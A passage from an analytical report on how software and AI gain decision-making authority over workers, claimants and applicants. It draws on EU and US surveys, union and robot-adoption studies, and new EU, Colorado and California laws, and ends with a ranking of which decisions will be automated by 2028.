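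*Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe* (Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these surveys, which the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran in all 27 EU member states. Interviewers called random mobile numbers between October 2024 and January 2025 and reached 70,316 people of working age. They asked workers whether automatic systems sometimes did managers' usual tasks with little or no human input.

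About 24% of workers said a device automatically allocated their hours, and 21% said one allocated their tasks. Smaller shares received automatic points or prizes (13%), appeared on automatic rankings (12%) or had to follow automated instructions (10%). Software set the pace of work for 5%.

About 7% of respondents said a system could automatically cancel or suspend their shifts if their performance score fell too low, which would be some 14 million of the EU's roughly 200 million workers. This was the question closest to decision authority, but it covered only what could happen, so it does not show how many people have actually lost shifts.

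| Country | Hours allocated automatically | Tasks allocated automatically | Shifts at risk from a low score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 32% | 30% | 16% |
| Poland | 27% | 40% | 5% |
| Belgium | 28% | 19% | 11% |
| Finland | 28% | 35% | 1% |
| Germany | 23% | 22% | 3% |
| Greece | 10% | 7% | 2% |

Finnish workers report almost as much automatic scheduling as Spanish workers, and more automatic allocation of tasks. But Spanish workers are 16 times as likely to say they could lose shifts because of a low score. Employers in a country can use software widely to assign work without using it much to punish people, and a single figure for "algorithmic management" would not show this difference.

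### Phones matter more than weak bargaining power

Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues also ran a regression on 37,269 workers to estimate how closely each characteristic is associated with algorithmic management when the others stay the same.

| Characteristic | Comparison group | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Uses only mobile devices at work | Uses no digital tools | +1.07 |
| Elementary occupation, such as cleaner or labourer | Service worker | −0.57 |
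| Union present in the workplace | No union | +0.07 |
| Citizen of another EU country | Citizen of the country | +0.01 |
| Citizen of a country outside the EU | Citizen of the country | +0.02 |
| Works in Poland | Works in Germany | +0.50 |
| Works in Spain | Works in Germany | +0.48 |

The publication describes the regression in two incompatible ways. The main text calls it a logit model of whether a worker faces any algorithmic management, which would mean that using only mobile devices nearly triples the odds. The note under the results says the regression models how many of the eight practices each worker reported, so the same coefficient would mean that using only mobile devices adds about one practice.

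The coefficient more likely refers to a count of practices. Workers who use only mobile devices reported 1.62 practices on average and those without digital tools reported 0.54, a gap of 1.08 that almost matches the coefficient. If so, a union's presence is associated with one extra practice for every 14 workers. The difference is small, but we would expect the opposite if employers mainly used software to manage people who could not object.

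The model explains only about 13% of the variation between workers, so it omits most of what determines whether software manages someone. Its coefficients cannot establish cause and effect.

The results for phones and elementary occupations make more sense together. Half of workers with little education use either no digital tools or only mobile devices, compared with fewer than one in ten highly educated workers. People with little education are therefore common both in the group that software manages most and in the group it manages least. A cleaner who gets her instructions from a supervisor in person leaves no digital record, but if her agency gives her a phone that lists the next room, software can direct and time her. This pattern supports the explanation based on digital measurement better than the one based on the power to object.

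Employers choose which workers get phones. If they gave phones to weaker workers to direct them, a regression that holds devices constant would understate the effect. But this can't explain why workers in elementary occupations report fewer practices, because their average is lower even before any adjustment, at 0.69 compared with 0.95 for all workers.

The near-zero result for foreign citizens is weaker evidence than it looks, because the survey covered only people who spoke a national language of the country where they lived. It therefore left out many of the migrants who would find it hardest to read a warning, phone a helpline or argue with a manager.

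Pay was not a significant predictor in the regression either, but the kind of software management varies with pay. For about 7% of workers, digital tools track their physical presence and automatically direct their work. These workers tend to earn less than average, report more stress and have less freedom in how they work. For another 9%, many of them in finance, digital tools monitor their computer activity and automatically evaluate them, and their pay is average or better. The 2% who face all four practices also have low pay and have spent less time in their jobs.

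These differences matter because software that directs workers' tasks and pace seems to affect them more than other practices do. *Algorithmic management and working conditions in Europe* (Mariscal De Gante Martin and Villani, 2026) analysed the same survey and found that this kind of software had the strongest links with lost discretion and more intense work. Low-paid workers may thus face about as much software management as others, but in a form that leaves them less discretion.

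Self-employed people show a similar split. About 56% of them use digital tools without significant monitoring or management by software, compared with 33% of employees. But they are about twice as likely as employees to face all four kinds at once (4.4%, compared with 2%). Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues suspect some of them depend heavily on one client, or are platform workers who do not describe themselves that way.

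In this survey, Spain and Poland best support the claim. Both have many temporary and precarious jobs, and an employer may not renew the contract of a temporary worker who objects to her schedule. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues suggest that labour market institutions could explain part of the difference between countries. They also suggest that works councils may be why German workers face relatively little physical tracking combined with automatic direction, despite the country's large manufacturing sector. But with only 27 countries, many other differences could produce the same pattern.

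### American workers: little difference by pay, a large one by race

The political scientist Alexander Hertel-Fernandez surveyed 1,273 American workers online in July 2024 through the polling company YouGov. He describes the results in *Estimating the prevalence of automated management and surveillance technologies at work* (Equitable Growth, 2024). The margin of error for the whole sample is 3.3 percentage points.

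About 34% said a system automatically assigned their schedules at least some of the time, and 32% said the same of their tasks. About 40% reported one or both. About 68% reported at least one form of electronic monitoring.

Answers were similar across education levels, and monitoring was about equally common at all levels of pay. This counts against the idea that monitoring reaches low-paid workers first because they usually have less power to object. But the comparison counts very different tools as monitoring, such as software that logs the websites an accountant visits and a scanner that times every item a warehouse worker handles.

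The differences by race were much larger.

| | White workers | Black workers | Hispanic workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedules set automatically at least sometimes | 30% | 52% | 46% |
| At least one form of electronic monitoring | 65% | 82% | 73% |

Estimates for smaller groups are less precise. If about 160 respondents were Black, the margin of error on the 52% would be around nine points. Even so, chance would not easily explain a 22-point gap.

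Hertel-Fernandez attributes the gap to Black and Hispanic workers more often working in occupations and industries with intensive monitoring. For occupation alone to produce the gap, Black and White workers would have to hold very different jobs. If software set schedules for 70% of workers in one group of occupations and 20% in all others, for example, 64% of Black workers but only 20% of White workers would have to be in the first group. Some of the gap may therefore also exist between people in similar jobs.

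The gap by race supports the claim more than the pay figures do, whichever explanation is right. If a disadvantaged group is concentrated in the jobs where employers introduce the software, that group can be affected first even when employers treat colleagues alike. But race is only an indirect measure of the power to object, and employers may also automate schedules in these jobs because staff turnover is high or shifts vary.

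### Do union members face more monitoring, or notice it more?

In the same survey, 85% of union members reported electronic monitoring, compared with 64% of other workers. The gap might exist because union members know more about the tools. In a second survey, in January and February 2025, Hertel-Fernandez asked 1,634 union members about their contracts. According to Equitable Growth's *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (2026), 38% said their contract had at least one provision on these technologies. Another 42% did not know, which leaves about 20% who said it had none.

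The most common provision, reported by 23%, requires employers to notify workers before introducing monitoring or automated tools. These notices alone could not explain the gap between union members and other workers. If employers monitored every worker, 64% of workers noticed without being notified, and the 23% of union members with a notification clause all noticed, about 72% of members would report monitoring, well below the actual 85%. But members can also learn about the tools from union representatives, so awareness may explain more of the gap than notices alone would.

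Employer size probably explains some of it too. In organisations with at least 1,000 workers, 88% of people reported monitoring, compared with 43% in those with fewer than ten. Large employers are also more likely to have unions. In the European regression, which adjusts for workplace size, workplaces with a union still have slightly more algorithmic management, so size is unlikely to be the whole explanation there.

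In the second survey, only about 18% of union members reported a right to an explanation of how their employer would use their data, and 12% a right to correct it. Education and retail workers were the least likely to report such clauses, although retail workers reported above-average monitoring. Black, Hispanic and less educated members were more likely than others to report these protections, so union contracts may offset some of their weaker position.

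These answers show what members believe, which may differ from what their contracts say. A worker who wrongly thinks she has no right to dispute a warning is unlikely to dispute it, so her mistake lowers the contest rate as much as if her contract didn't include that right.

### Employers with worker representatives

Surveying managers can avoid the problem of staff not knowing about the software, because managers should know about their own tools. *Contested Transparency* (Belloc, Burdin and colleagues, 2023) used a 2019 survey of managers at more than 21,000 European workplaces with at least ten employees. Of these workplaces, 27% used data analytics to monitor employees' performance, and about a quarter had a union, works council or similar body.

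Workplaces with worker representatives were 3.6 percentage points more likely to use this monitoring than those without them, after adjusting for country, industry, size and several other characteristics. The result held after also adjusting for strikes and a poor working atmosphere, so it does not seem to arise simply because employers with hostile unions want more control.

Unmeasured differences could still explain the link between representation and monitoring. Belloc and colleagues therefore also used a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases just above and just below a cut-off. Many European countries give employees the right to set up a representative body only when a workplace or firm reaches a certain size. If the threshold is 20 employees, a workplace with 21 should be much like one with 19, except that its staff have this right. A sudden difference in monitoring at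 the threshold would suggest that representation affects monitoring.

The researchers aligned the thresholds from different countries and compared workplaces within four employees of them. Representation was 4.6 percentage points more common just above the threshold than just below it, and digital monitoring was also more common. They found no such jump at several invented thresholds, and no sign that employers were keeping workplaces just small enough to avoid the rules.

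The equal size of the two jumps is a reason for caution. If the threshold affected monitoring only by giving some workplaces representatives, every one of those workplaces must have started monitoring as a result. This is hard to believe when the ordinary comparison found a difference of only 3.6 points. Other regulations may begin at the same threshold, or employers may change their practices as soon as staff gain the right to organise. The estimate may also be too high by chance. The effect on monitoring was not statistically significant in narrower comparisons or among firms with a single site. The design is therefore better evidence that representation does not prevent monitoring than that it causes monitoring.

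Belloc, Burdin and Landini (2023), in *Advanced Technologies and Worker Voice*, studied Italian firms around the threshold of 15 employees, above which workers can set up a representative body. Representation raised purchases of advanced digital tools by 6 points but had no clear effect on purchases of robots, and the results depended on how the researchers specified the model. An earlier German study, which they cite, found instead that works councils reduced the use of digital technologies, except in plants where many workers did physically demanding jobs.

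### Why a voice for workers could help employers adopt monitoring

In the model in *Contested Transparency*, an employer who installs digital monitoring pays for the system and for reorganising the work around it. She can then more credibly threaten to dismiss people who work too little, and she has better information about how to organise production. But workers who resent the monitoring may put in less effort.

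Worker representatives affect all four terms. They make installation more expensive, because the employer has to negotiate with them. They limit how she can use the data for discipline and may also restrict uses that would improve production. But their safeguards make workers resent the system less. The invented numbers below show how this last effect can outweigh the others.

| Effect on the employer's profit | Without representatives | With representatives |
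|---|---|---|
| Installation and negotiation | −10 | −12 |
| Stronger threat of dismissal | +12 | +9 |
| Better information about the work | +8 | +7 |
| Effort lost through resentment | −15 | −3 |
| Total | −5 | +1 |

This employer would lose money on monitoring without representatives, so she would not install it. With representatives, she would gain slightly from monitoring, though she could use it less freely against her staff. If resentment cost her only 5 without representatives, the result would be reversed, because she would gain 5 from monitoring without their help. The model allows either outcome, so we need data to tell which is more common.

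Employers can therefore adopt more software while giving it less authority over workers, as at UPS, so a positive link between unions and monitoring does not refute the claim being tested.

Some direct evidence suggests that consultation can make a system more acceptable. In a laboratory experiment described in *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management* (Milanez, 2025), workers, managers and works council representatives could agree on a design that they thought would preserve productivity gains and improve jobs. Milanez recommends larger trials in other sectors and countries, since people discussing a hypothetical system may compromise more easily than those whose jobs depend on it.

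### What managers in six countries reported

The OECD surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers about 15 ways of using software to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers. The European figures below are averages for France, Germany, Italy and Spain.

| Firms that use software to | United States | Europe | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do at least one of the 15 things | 90% | 79% | 40% |
| Instruct workers | 90% | 69% | 25% |
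| Monitor workers | 90% | 67% | 32% |
| Evaluate workers | 90% | 35% | 11% |

The gap between the United States and Europe is widest for evaluation, where the consequences for workers can be most serious. This fits the claim, because most private-sector American workers without a union have little protection against dismissal. But Japan's low figures may reflect its less digitalised businesses, which the OECD mentions, more than its workers' power to object. Germany and Spain also have the same overall rate, 78%, even though Spanish workers report much more algorithmic management than German workers do.

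Across all the countries, 23% of firms used software to reward good performance and only 14% used it to penalize poor performance. Staff resistance was the second most common reason for not adopting any of the tools, after cost, in every country except the United States, where managers more often mentioned a lack of skills. This suggests that workers' objections affect employers' decisions, at least where staff have some means of resisting.

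Firms that say they consult their workers may not be consulting the ones whom the software manages. TUAC's *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections*, a response from the body that represents trade unions at the OECD, notes that 63% of firms reported consultation but mainly consulted managers.

The high adoption rates partly reflect a broad definition. OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) counts software that fully or partially automates a manager's tasks, so a program that only suggests a work schedule qualifies. The survey also counts firms instead of workers. A company with 1,000 employees counts as an adopter even if it uses software to schedule only the 50 people in its warehouse. This is one reason 90% of American managers report such tools while only 40% of American workers say that software assigns their schedules or tasks.

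### A question about approval is missing

Small changes in wording also produce very different figures. Eurofound's *A new world of work* reports that a computer program determines when 10% of workers have to work, less than half the 24% in the Joint Research Centre's survey. The two surveys took place at about the same time. The 10% figure comes from the 2024 European Working Conditions Survey, which involved more than 36,600 interviews in 35 countries, according to Eurofound's *Prevalence of algorithmic management in the EU by sector (%)* (2026).

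The different sets of countries may explain part of this gap, but the questions also differ. The Joint Research Centre asked whether a device automatically allocated people's hours, and told them to count only systems with little or no human input. Eurofound's survey asked whether a program determined when they worked. Suppose a café manager writes the rota herself and an app sends it to her staff. A waiter who sees only the notification might well say yes to the first question, even though his manager set his hours. He might answer the second question differently.

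Workers can also be unaware of software that has authority over them. Someone who stops getting good shifts may blame her supervisor when the cause is a score. UNI Europa, a federation of service-sector unions, headlined its own survey of workers *Algorithmic management*: "1 in 3 workers left in the dark". If people with less power also get less information, surveys of workers will understate how much software manages them, which would bias the results against the claim. If union members are better informed, their answers would make unionised workplaces look more automated than they are.

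The surveys also cover only workers, so they leave out many of the people with the least power to object. They don't measure how often software refuses people benefits, rejects job applicants or denies callers refunds, and can therefore test only part of the claim.

A better survey would ask each worker about the last time software changed her shifts, gave her a warning or cut her pay. It would ask whether a person approved the decision before it took effect and, if she complained, whether anyone reversed it. Asking her manager the same questions would show how often workers are wrong about whether a person or the software made the decision. Researchers could then compare workers with similar jobs, devices and employers but different contracts, to see whether those less able to object were more often subject to decisions that nobody had approved.

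## Which features of a setting predict early authority

The six cases extend the comparison beyond workers to benefit claimants, callers and job applicants, but the quality of the evidence for them varies a lot.

| | Warehouses | Ride-hailing and delivery | Call centres | Welfare | Coding agents | Andon Market |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital measurement | Every scan | Every trip | Every call | Income records, sometimes for the wrong period | Every file and test | Messages and cameras |
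| Similar decisions | Many | Very many | Very many | Many | Many | Very few |
| Checking and reversal | Easy for warnings, hard for lost jobs | Easy to reopen an account, hard to restore lost income | Easy for small refunds | Slow | Minutes, until release | Easy for rotas, hard for dismissals |
| Who bears most errors | Workers | Drivers and couriers | Callers and staff | Claimants | Developers, until release | Staff and applicants |
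| Contest rate | Unknown | Unknown, but many Texans won their accounts back | Unknown, probably low for small sums | Unknown, but 2% appealed in the Robodebt pilot | Probably high | Probably near zero for applicants |
| Labour cost of review | Low per dismissal | Low per closure, prohibitive per match | High compared with a small refund | High | High compared with a typical mistake | Trivial |
| Main legal limits | Quota laws, some union contracts | GDPR, Platform Work Directive | Few for small refusals | The statute behind each benefit | Few | Employment law, for staff |
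| Highest level of authority | 3 for warnings, disputed for dismissals | 5 for some closures, which Uber disputes | 4 for assigning calls, unknown for refusals | 4, and 5 in practice for people who got no proper notice | 3 | 5 in practice for some applicants |

The claim under test depends on the contest rate, which nobody has measured in any of these cases. Decisions at the same level can also differ greatly in importance, since level 4 authority over a rota does much less harm than level 4 authority over a debt.

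### Powerful people under software, and weak people without it

The six cases all attracted attention because software was already deciding something, or seemed to be, so they are a poor sample for finding causes. Suppose there were 1,000 settings, and the affected people had little power to object in 600 of them. If software decided alone in a tenth of those 600 and a tenth of the other 400, it would do so in 60 and 40 settings respectively. Someone who studied only those 100 settings would find that most involved people with little power to object, and might wrongly conclude that software is more likely to be given authority over such people.

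Settings that the claim would not predict help to correct for this.

| | Good digital records and many similar decisions | Poor records or few similar decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Little power to object | Software decides: platform work, benefit debts | People decide: domestic cleaning, much farm work |
| Strong power to object | Software decides: securities trading, card-fraud blocks | People decide: choosing a company's chief executive |

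In securities trading, programs buy and sell without anyone approving each order. The firms on both sides, which have money and lawyers, accept this because a price can change before a person finishes reading the order. A firm whose program malfunctions also usually loses its own money, so it has good reason to test the program carefully.

Automated trading probably played a part in the Flash Crash of 2010, when American share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor note in *AI as Normal Technology* that the crash led to new curbs such as circuit breakers, which pause trading after a sharp fall. Trading firms did not go back to approving orders by hand. A benefits agency could similarly halt all its debt notices once tribunals had cancelled a set number of them.

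False alarms do little damage when the people affected can clear them quickly, even if most alarms are false. Banks, for example, use software to score each card payment while the customer waits and to refuse those that look fraudulent. Suppose that 1,000 of every million payments are fraudulent, and that the software stops 800 of them along with 5,000 honest ones. About 86% of its refusals are then wrong, not far from the 93% for Michigan's unreviewed fraud findings. But a card customer can often confirm the payment by text message and try again a minute later.

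People who clean private homes or pick crops often have very little power to object. Many work without a written contract, and some depend on their employer for a visa or housing. But a householder with one cleaner has few records and no use for a program that manages cleaners. The low figures for elementary occupations in the EU survey are consistent with this, though they cover many other jobs too. If the same cleaner starts getting clients through an app, the app can stop offering her work, even though her bargaining position is no weaker than before.

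### What software needs before it can decide

Software needs some digital record of a person to make decisions about them, but the record can be inadequate. Robodebt issued debts based on annual income figures when it needed fortnightly ones.

The software also needs a way to carry out its decisions. Where software reached level 4 or 5, it usually carried them out by changing a record, for example by closing an account, adding a debt or rejecting an application. This is one reason automatic account closures came before fully automatic dismissals in warehouses.

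Software used to need a large volume of similar decisions almost everywhere it was given authority, because someone had to build each system for its task. If a program costs $500,000 to build and saves $4 per decision, it needs 125,000 decisions to pay for itself. A general-purpose AI agent that costs $5,000 to set up and saves the same amount needs only 1,250. Andon Market gave an agent authority over a staff of three, though as an experiment. If set-up costs keep falling, small landlords and shops could use such agents too, and volume will become a worse predictor of where software gets authority.

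The other features only make early authority more or less likely. Developers stopped approving each step partly because changes were easy to reverse, but Robodebt had authority even though its debts were slow to reverse. Expensive reviewers give an operator a reason to drop review, yet Uber could easily have afforded to check the accounts it permanently closed for low ratings. A system can gain authority even where people have the power to object, as traders and developers show, and a lack of that power is not enough by itself, as domestic cleaners show.

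### Who may punish or refuse without review

A narrower claim is that organisations adopt software where there are many decisions to make and the results can be measured, and that they give it more freedom to punish or refuse people without review when those people have little power to object.

UPS and Amazon both track workers closely, but the UPS union contract limits discipline based on the tracking. Deutsche Telekom's works council accepted software but kept individual performance data from managers. At Andon Market, an AI agent could reject job applicants on its own but could not dismiss an employee. Uber ended the account closures and suspensions that the Dutch regulator had objected to, but kept automatic matching.

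Other cases fit less well:

- Card customers can complain loudly or change banks, but software still refuses their payments without review.
- Platform workers in Texas won back many of their accounts, so they clearly did object, yet the platforms kept deactivating people.
- Robodebt's designers planned to have staff help the claimants who were least able to respond.
- Dutch parents had very little power to object, but officials made many of the harshest decisions about them.

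The cost model explains the first two exceptions, because lifting a card block or reopening an account costs the operator little. The proposition works better if its second half refers to what a wrongful refusal costs the operator, since a weak ability to object is only one reason this cost is low.

The Dutch affair still doesn't fit, because the harsh treatment didn't require automation. Robodebt's planned help for vulnerable people doesn't fit either, and suggests that agencies sometimes consider more than cost. Because the revised proposition came from the same cases it explains, only new cases can test it properly. Tenant screening would be a good test, because large landlords handle many similar applications and rejected tenants differ widely in their means of objecting.

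### Replacing workers instead of managing them

A robot that welds car doors makes no decisions about the welder, even if his employer later dismisses him. The number of robots in a country is therefore a poor measure of how much authority software has over its workers. The two can even move in opposite directions, because an employer who cannot easily control or dismiss staff has a reason to use robots and need fewer staff.

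Presidente (2022), in *Institutions, Holdup and Automation*, offers an explanation based on the order in which firms spend money. A firm builds its plant first and bargains over wages afterwards. If some of the investment would be worthless without production, workers can demand more by threatening to strike. In slightly simplified notation, his model sets the wage at

w = β × [R − K × (1 − σ)]

where R is the revenue from one worker's output, K is the cost of the capital she uses, σ is the share of that cost the firm would lose if production stopped, and β is her bargaining power, from 0 to 1.

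Suppose revenue (R) is 100, capital (K) costs 60 and workers' bargaining power (β) is 0.4. If the firm could recover all its capital, the wage would be 16 and the firm would keep 24 after capital costs. If it would lose 80% of the capital, the wage would rise to 35.2 and the firm would keep only 4.8. With the same loss but a β of 0.1, the firm would keep 31.2. Robots can't strike, so they are most attractive to a firm whose workers have strong bargaining power and whose equipment can't be resold.

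Presidente tested this with data on industrial robots in OECD countries. In industries with high unrecoverable costs, labour-friendly institutions were associated with roughly 0.2 to 0.4 more new robots a year per thousand workers. This pattern appeared for constitutional labour rights, strong employee representation and the share of workers under union agreements, but only the result for representation was statistically significant at the 5% level. Union membership had no clear link to robot adoption. In a separate comparison of 53 countries, differences in labour institutions accounted for up to 34% of the variation in robot adoption.

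Presidente warns that the evidence is not necessarily causal, because his data cover whole industries instead of individual firms. Strong institutions were also associated with less total investment. In countries with constitutional labour rights, total investment per worker was about 26% lower in the industries with high unrecoverable costs. His explanation is that most equipment still needs workers, who can bargain for part of its returns.

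Unions may therefore limit software's authority over their members while giving employers another reason to replace them. Employers don't always dismiss the workers they replace. Belloc and colleagues cite two German studies in which workers exposed to automation got extra training and moved to more skilled tasks in the same firm. Farm workers' low wages and weak bargaining power, by contrast, give growers less reason to buy harvesting machines and less need for software to control the pickers.

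### Do consequential uses spread slowly?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will take decades to transform the economy, and that it will spread most slowly where mistakes have serious consequences. They had earlier compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals by predicting what they will do, in fields such as criminal justice, insurance and child protection. Most relied on simple statistical models that were decades old.

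In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor give safety as a major reason for the slow adoption of AI. Epic, a health software company, sold a tool for predicting sepsis that had seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the tool's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors would do only after suspecting an infection. Errors like this are hard to find before release, so Narayanan and Kapoor predict that slow adoption will remain the norm for consequential tasks.

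Narayanan restated the argument at a machine-learning conference in Seoul in 2026. In AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he says an agent can for now have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, working where the stakes are high, and being automated. His team found that the accuracy of leading companies' models had risen dramatically over about two years, while their reliability had risen by only five or ten percentage points. Reliability matters because an agent with 70% accuracy might fail unpredictably at any task, and an operator then couldn't safely automate any of them. If the agent always succeeded at the same 70% of tasks, the operator could automate those.

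Other evidence from 2026 partly supports him. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions says its staff will decide the Universal Credit cases that an AI model selects. Andon Labs left the dismissal of an employee to humans. Fewer than 1% of the agent actions Anthropic sampled appeared irreversible.

But software can gain authority quickly even when new AI methods spread slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves observe that simpler models are already widely used in consequential decisions. Australia's Robodebt scheme, for example, calculated welfare debts using little more than division.

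The argument also assumes that the organisation using the software suffers when it fails. When a hospital's software misses sepsis, patients die and the hospital may face lawsuits. But an agency that wrongly accuses claimants of fraud may collect money from them for years before the mistake costs it anything. Poor reliability does less to slow the handover of authority in that case, especially if most of the errors are refusals that save the agency money.

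Luna, the general-purpose agent at Andon Market, is a small counterexample on timing, because it was rejecting job applicants in April 2026, less than four years after language models came into wide use. One experimental shop can't show how common this is, but it shows that an operator can skip the slow stages when rejected people are unlikely to cause it any trouble.

According to the essay, regulation such as the EU AI Act also slows adoption. The EU has since postponed the most relevant part of the act.

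### How new laws change operators' costs

The AI Act imposes special duties on high-risk systems, which include many of those used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. These duties were due to apply to stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect six days earlier moved the date to 2 December 2027 (National Law Review, 2026). For AI embedded in products, the date is 2 August 2028. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), the delay gives the EU time to publish technical standards, and regulators will presume that firms following them comply.

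The EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to design them for human oversight, and requires organisations that use the systems to assign that oversight to competent people. The act doesn't require a person to approve every decision, but once an operator has to employ trained overseers, reviewing one more refusal costs less. Fines also raise the operator's loss from errors that nobody contests. Both effects will mostly begin in December 2027, so the GDPR and national laws on platform work will matter more until then.

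Colorado's law takes effect sooner, on 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge by Elon Musk's xAI delays it, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). It replaces an earlier act that never took effect. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies when software plays more than a trivial part in decisions on jobs, housing, education, lending, insurance, health care or public benefits. Operators must give notice that they use such software and, within 30 days of an adverse decision, explain the software's role and how to ask for a human review.

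The bill requires the reviewer to have training, relevant evidence and the authority to change the decision, and the reviewer may not simply defer to the software. A clerk with forty seconds per case would not meet this standard. The attorney general must adopt detailed rules before the law takes effect. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) set a public hearing for 26 October.

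Colorado still allows level 4, since the review comes after the decision and only if someone asks for it. An operator also only has to offer the review "to the extent commercially reasonable". This could excuse operators from offering it when it costs them more than it saves, which is when they would drop it anyway.

The notices should raise the contest rate, but perhaps not enough to bring back advance review. In the cost model's first example, raising the rate from 2% to 10% increases the expected loss per decision from $0.50 to $2.50, still less than the $4 cost of a review.

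The Colorado General Assembly also left out several types of decisions in which software already has a lot of authority, including routine scheduling, customer-service triage, content moderation and fraud prevention. The employment rules cover only work that creates or may create an employer-employee relationship, so they would not cover drivers who are contractors. The privacy group EPIC notes in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* that only the attorney general can enforce the law. People who have lost a home or a job because of a wrongful decision can't sue under it.

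California has set a firmer limit on dismissals in SB 947, which applies from 1 July 2027 to public and private employers of any size. It was one of several laws on AI at work that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, according to ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). Its sponsor called it the first of its kind in the country, according to the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026).

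The law firm CDF Labor Law explains in *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) that employers may not discipline or dismiss anyone based solely on software. If they rely mainly on software, a person must corroborate the decision with the underlying data or other evidence, such as personnel files or witness interviews. If the person can't, the employer may not use the software's output. This keeps dismissals at level 2. A union contract can waive the law if it meets certain conditions.

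The penalty may be too small to make employers comply. Suppose it takes a manager two hours, at $40 an hour, to corroborate a dismissal. With a $500 penalty, an employer who considers only the money would skip this step unless the chance of a penalty was above 16%. The state's Labor Commissioner can also order an employer to give the worker her job back, which may deter employers more than the penalty does.

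Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in October 2025 because he thought it went too far. That bill would also have limited the use of AI in scheduling, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Governor Vetoes No Robo Bosses Act*. So Colorado and California have put more limits on software that fires workers than on software that sets their hours.

### A ranking for 2027–28

The probabilities below are judgements based on the cases, surveys and laws. Each is the chance that, by the end of 2028, at least a fifth of large operators in the United States and the EU will let software make the decision without a person approving it first. For public services, the operators are government agencies, hospitals or courts.

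| Rank | Decision | Probability | What would count against a high ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refusing a customer's refund or blocking an account | 90% | Company records show that staff approve most refusals before customers hear of them |
| 2 | Assigning or withdrawing shifts | 85% | Workers and managers, asked about the latest change, both report that a manager approved it |
| 3 | Rejecting a job applicant at the first stage | 75% | Audits find that recruiters read most applications before rejecting them |
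| 4 | Selecting a benefit claimant for review | 65% | Agencies' logs show that caseworkers examine and often cancel the software's selections |
| 5 | Rejecting a tenant | 50% | |
| 6 | Sending an immigration application to a slower or stricter queue | 40% | |
| 7 | Deciding a patient's diagnosis or treatment | 7% | |
| 8 | Ruling on a contested court case | 1% | |

AI systems will first get real authority over decisions about refunds and accounts, because the records are complete, the decisions are numerous and few laws protect people who lose small sums. This prediction is more certain for temporary account blocks than for permanent closures, because European regulators have already punished companies for automated closures of workers' accounts.

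Software already sets many workers' hours, and American lawmakers have mostly allowed this. Using software to withdraw shifts as a punishment is less likely to become common, because a court or regulator could treat that as discipline.

Employers get many applications for most jobs and lose little when software rejects a good candidate, as long as other good ones remain. Colorado's notices will help applicants in that state object, and Article 22 of the GDPR already restricts fully automated rejections that have significant effects in the EU. But applicants rarely know how an employer reached its decision, so enforcement is difficult.

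The 65% estimate for benefits covers only the choice of whom to review. The chance that a fifth of agencies will let software stop payments is much lower, perhaps 20%, because Robodebt and the Michigan scandal made the political and legal risks clear. Tenant screening ranks a little lower than benefit reviews because the person who receives a screening company's score often still makes the decision. Large landlords with standard cut-offs are the most likely to remove that human decision.

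Immigration triage is the most useful setting for testing the original claim that people's lack of power to object matters most. Many applicants live abroad, can't vote in the country they hope to enter and can't get its visa from anyone else. If the claim were right, software should already have more authority here than over customers' refunds. Immigration triage ranks lower because governments are cautious about border security and documents from many countries are difficult to check. The claim would look much stronger if most immigration agencies automated triage before most companies automated refunds.

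Doctors and hospitals bear more of the consequences of medical errors, and the law often reserves clinical decisions for them. Another of California's new laws requires licensed health workers to remain the decision makers in clinical settings (Merchant, 2026, *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US*). An insurer's refusal to pay for treatment, by contrast, resembles a refused refund and would rank close to tenant screening, because the insurer saves money when a patient does not appeal.

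Contested court cases come last because both sides can object and the law gives the decision to a judge. Courts are more likely to start with undefended debt claims, because these are numerous, the documents are often digital, and the defendant has not replied.

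## Where failures happen first and where they are noticed first

If software first gets authority over refunds, shifts and job applications, its mistakes will start to accumulate there. But the public may first hear about mistakes made elsewhere, because people notice and challenge some kinds of mistakes far more often than others.

Suppose two companies each let software make 10,000 decisions a month, and 5% of each company's decisions are wrong, or 500 a month. The first company's customers contest 2% of those errors, producing 10 complaints, while the second company's customers contest 40%, producing 200. Someone who looked only at complaints would think the second company's software was 20 times worse, although both programs have the same error rate.

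The contest rate also affects how many people the software wrongs before anyone looks into it. If a regulator investigates after a certain number of complaints, then

wrong decisions before an investigation = complaints needed ÷ contest rate

With a threshold of 20 complaints, that is 1,000 wrong decisions at the first company and 50 at the second. The first company takes two months to reach the threshold, and the second takes about three days. The error rate does not appear in the formula, but it affects the timing. If the first company cut its error rate to 1%, it would take ten months to reach 20 complaints, and it would still have wronged 1,000 people by then.

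When one faulty rule has wronged thousands of people in the same way, a single complaint can be enough to fix the problem, but only if the operator corrects the rule for everyone. That did not happen when claimants won their Robodebt appeals.

### Denied treatment in private Medicare plans

Few operators publish how often people contest their decisions, but the US government requires some health insurers to report it. Medicare Advantage plans are private alternatives to government-run Medicare and had 33 million members in 2024. Nearly all members need the insurer's approval in advance for some services, a requirement called prior authorization.

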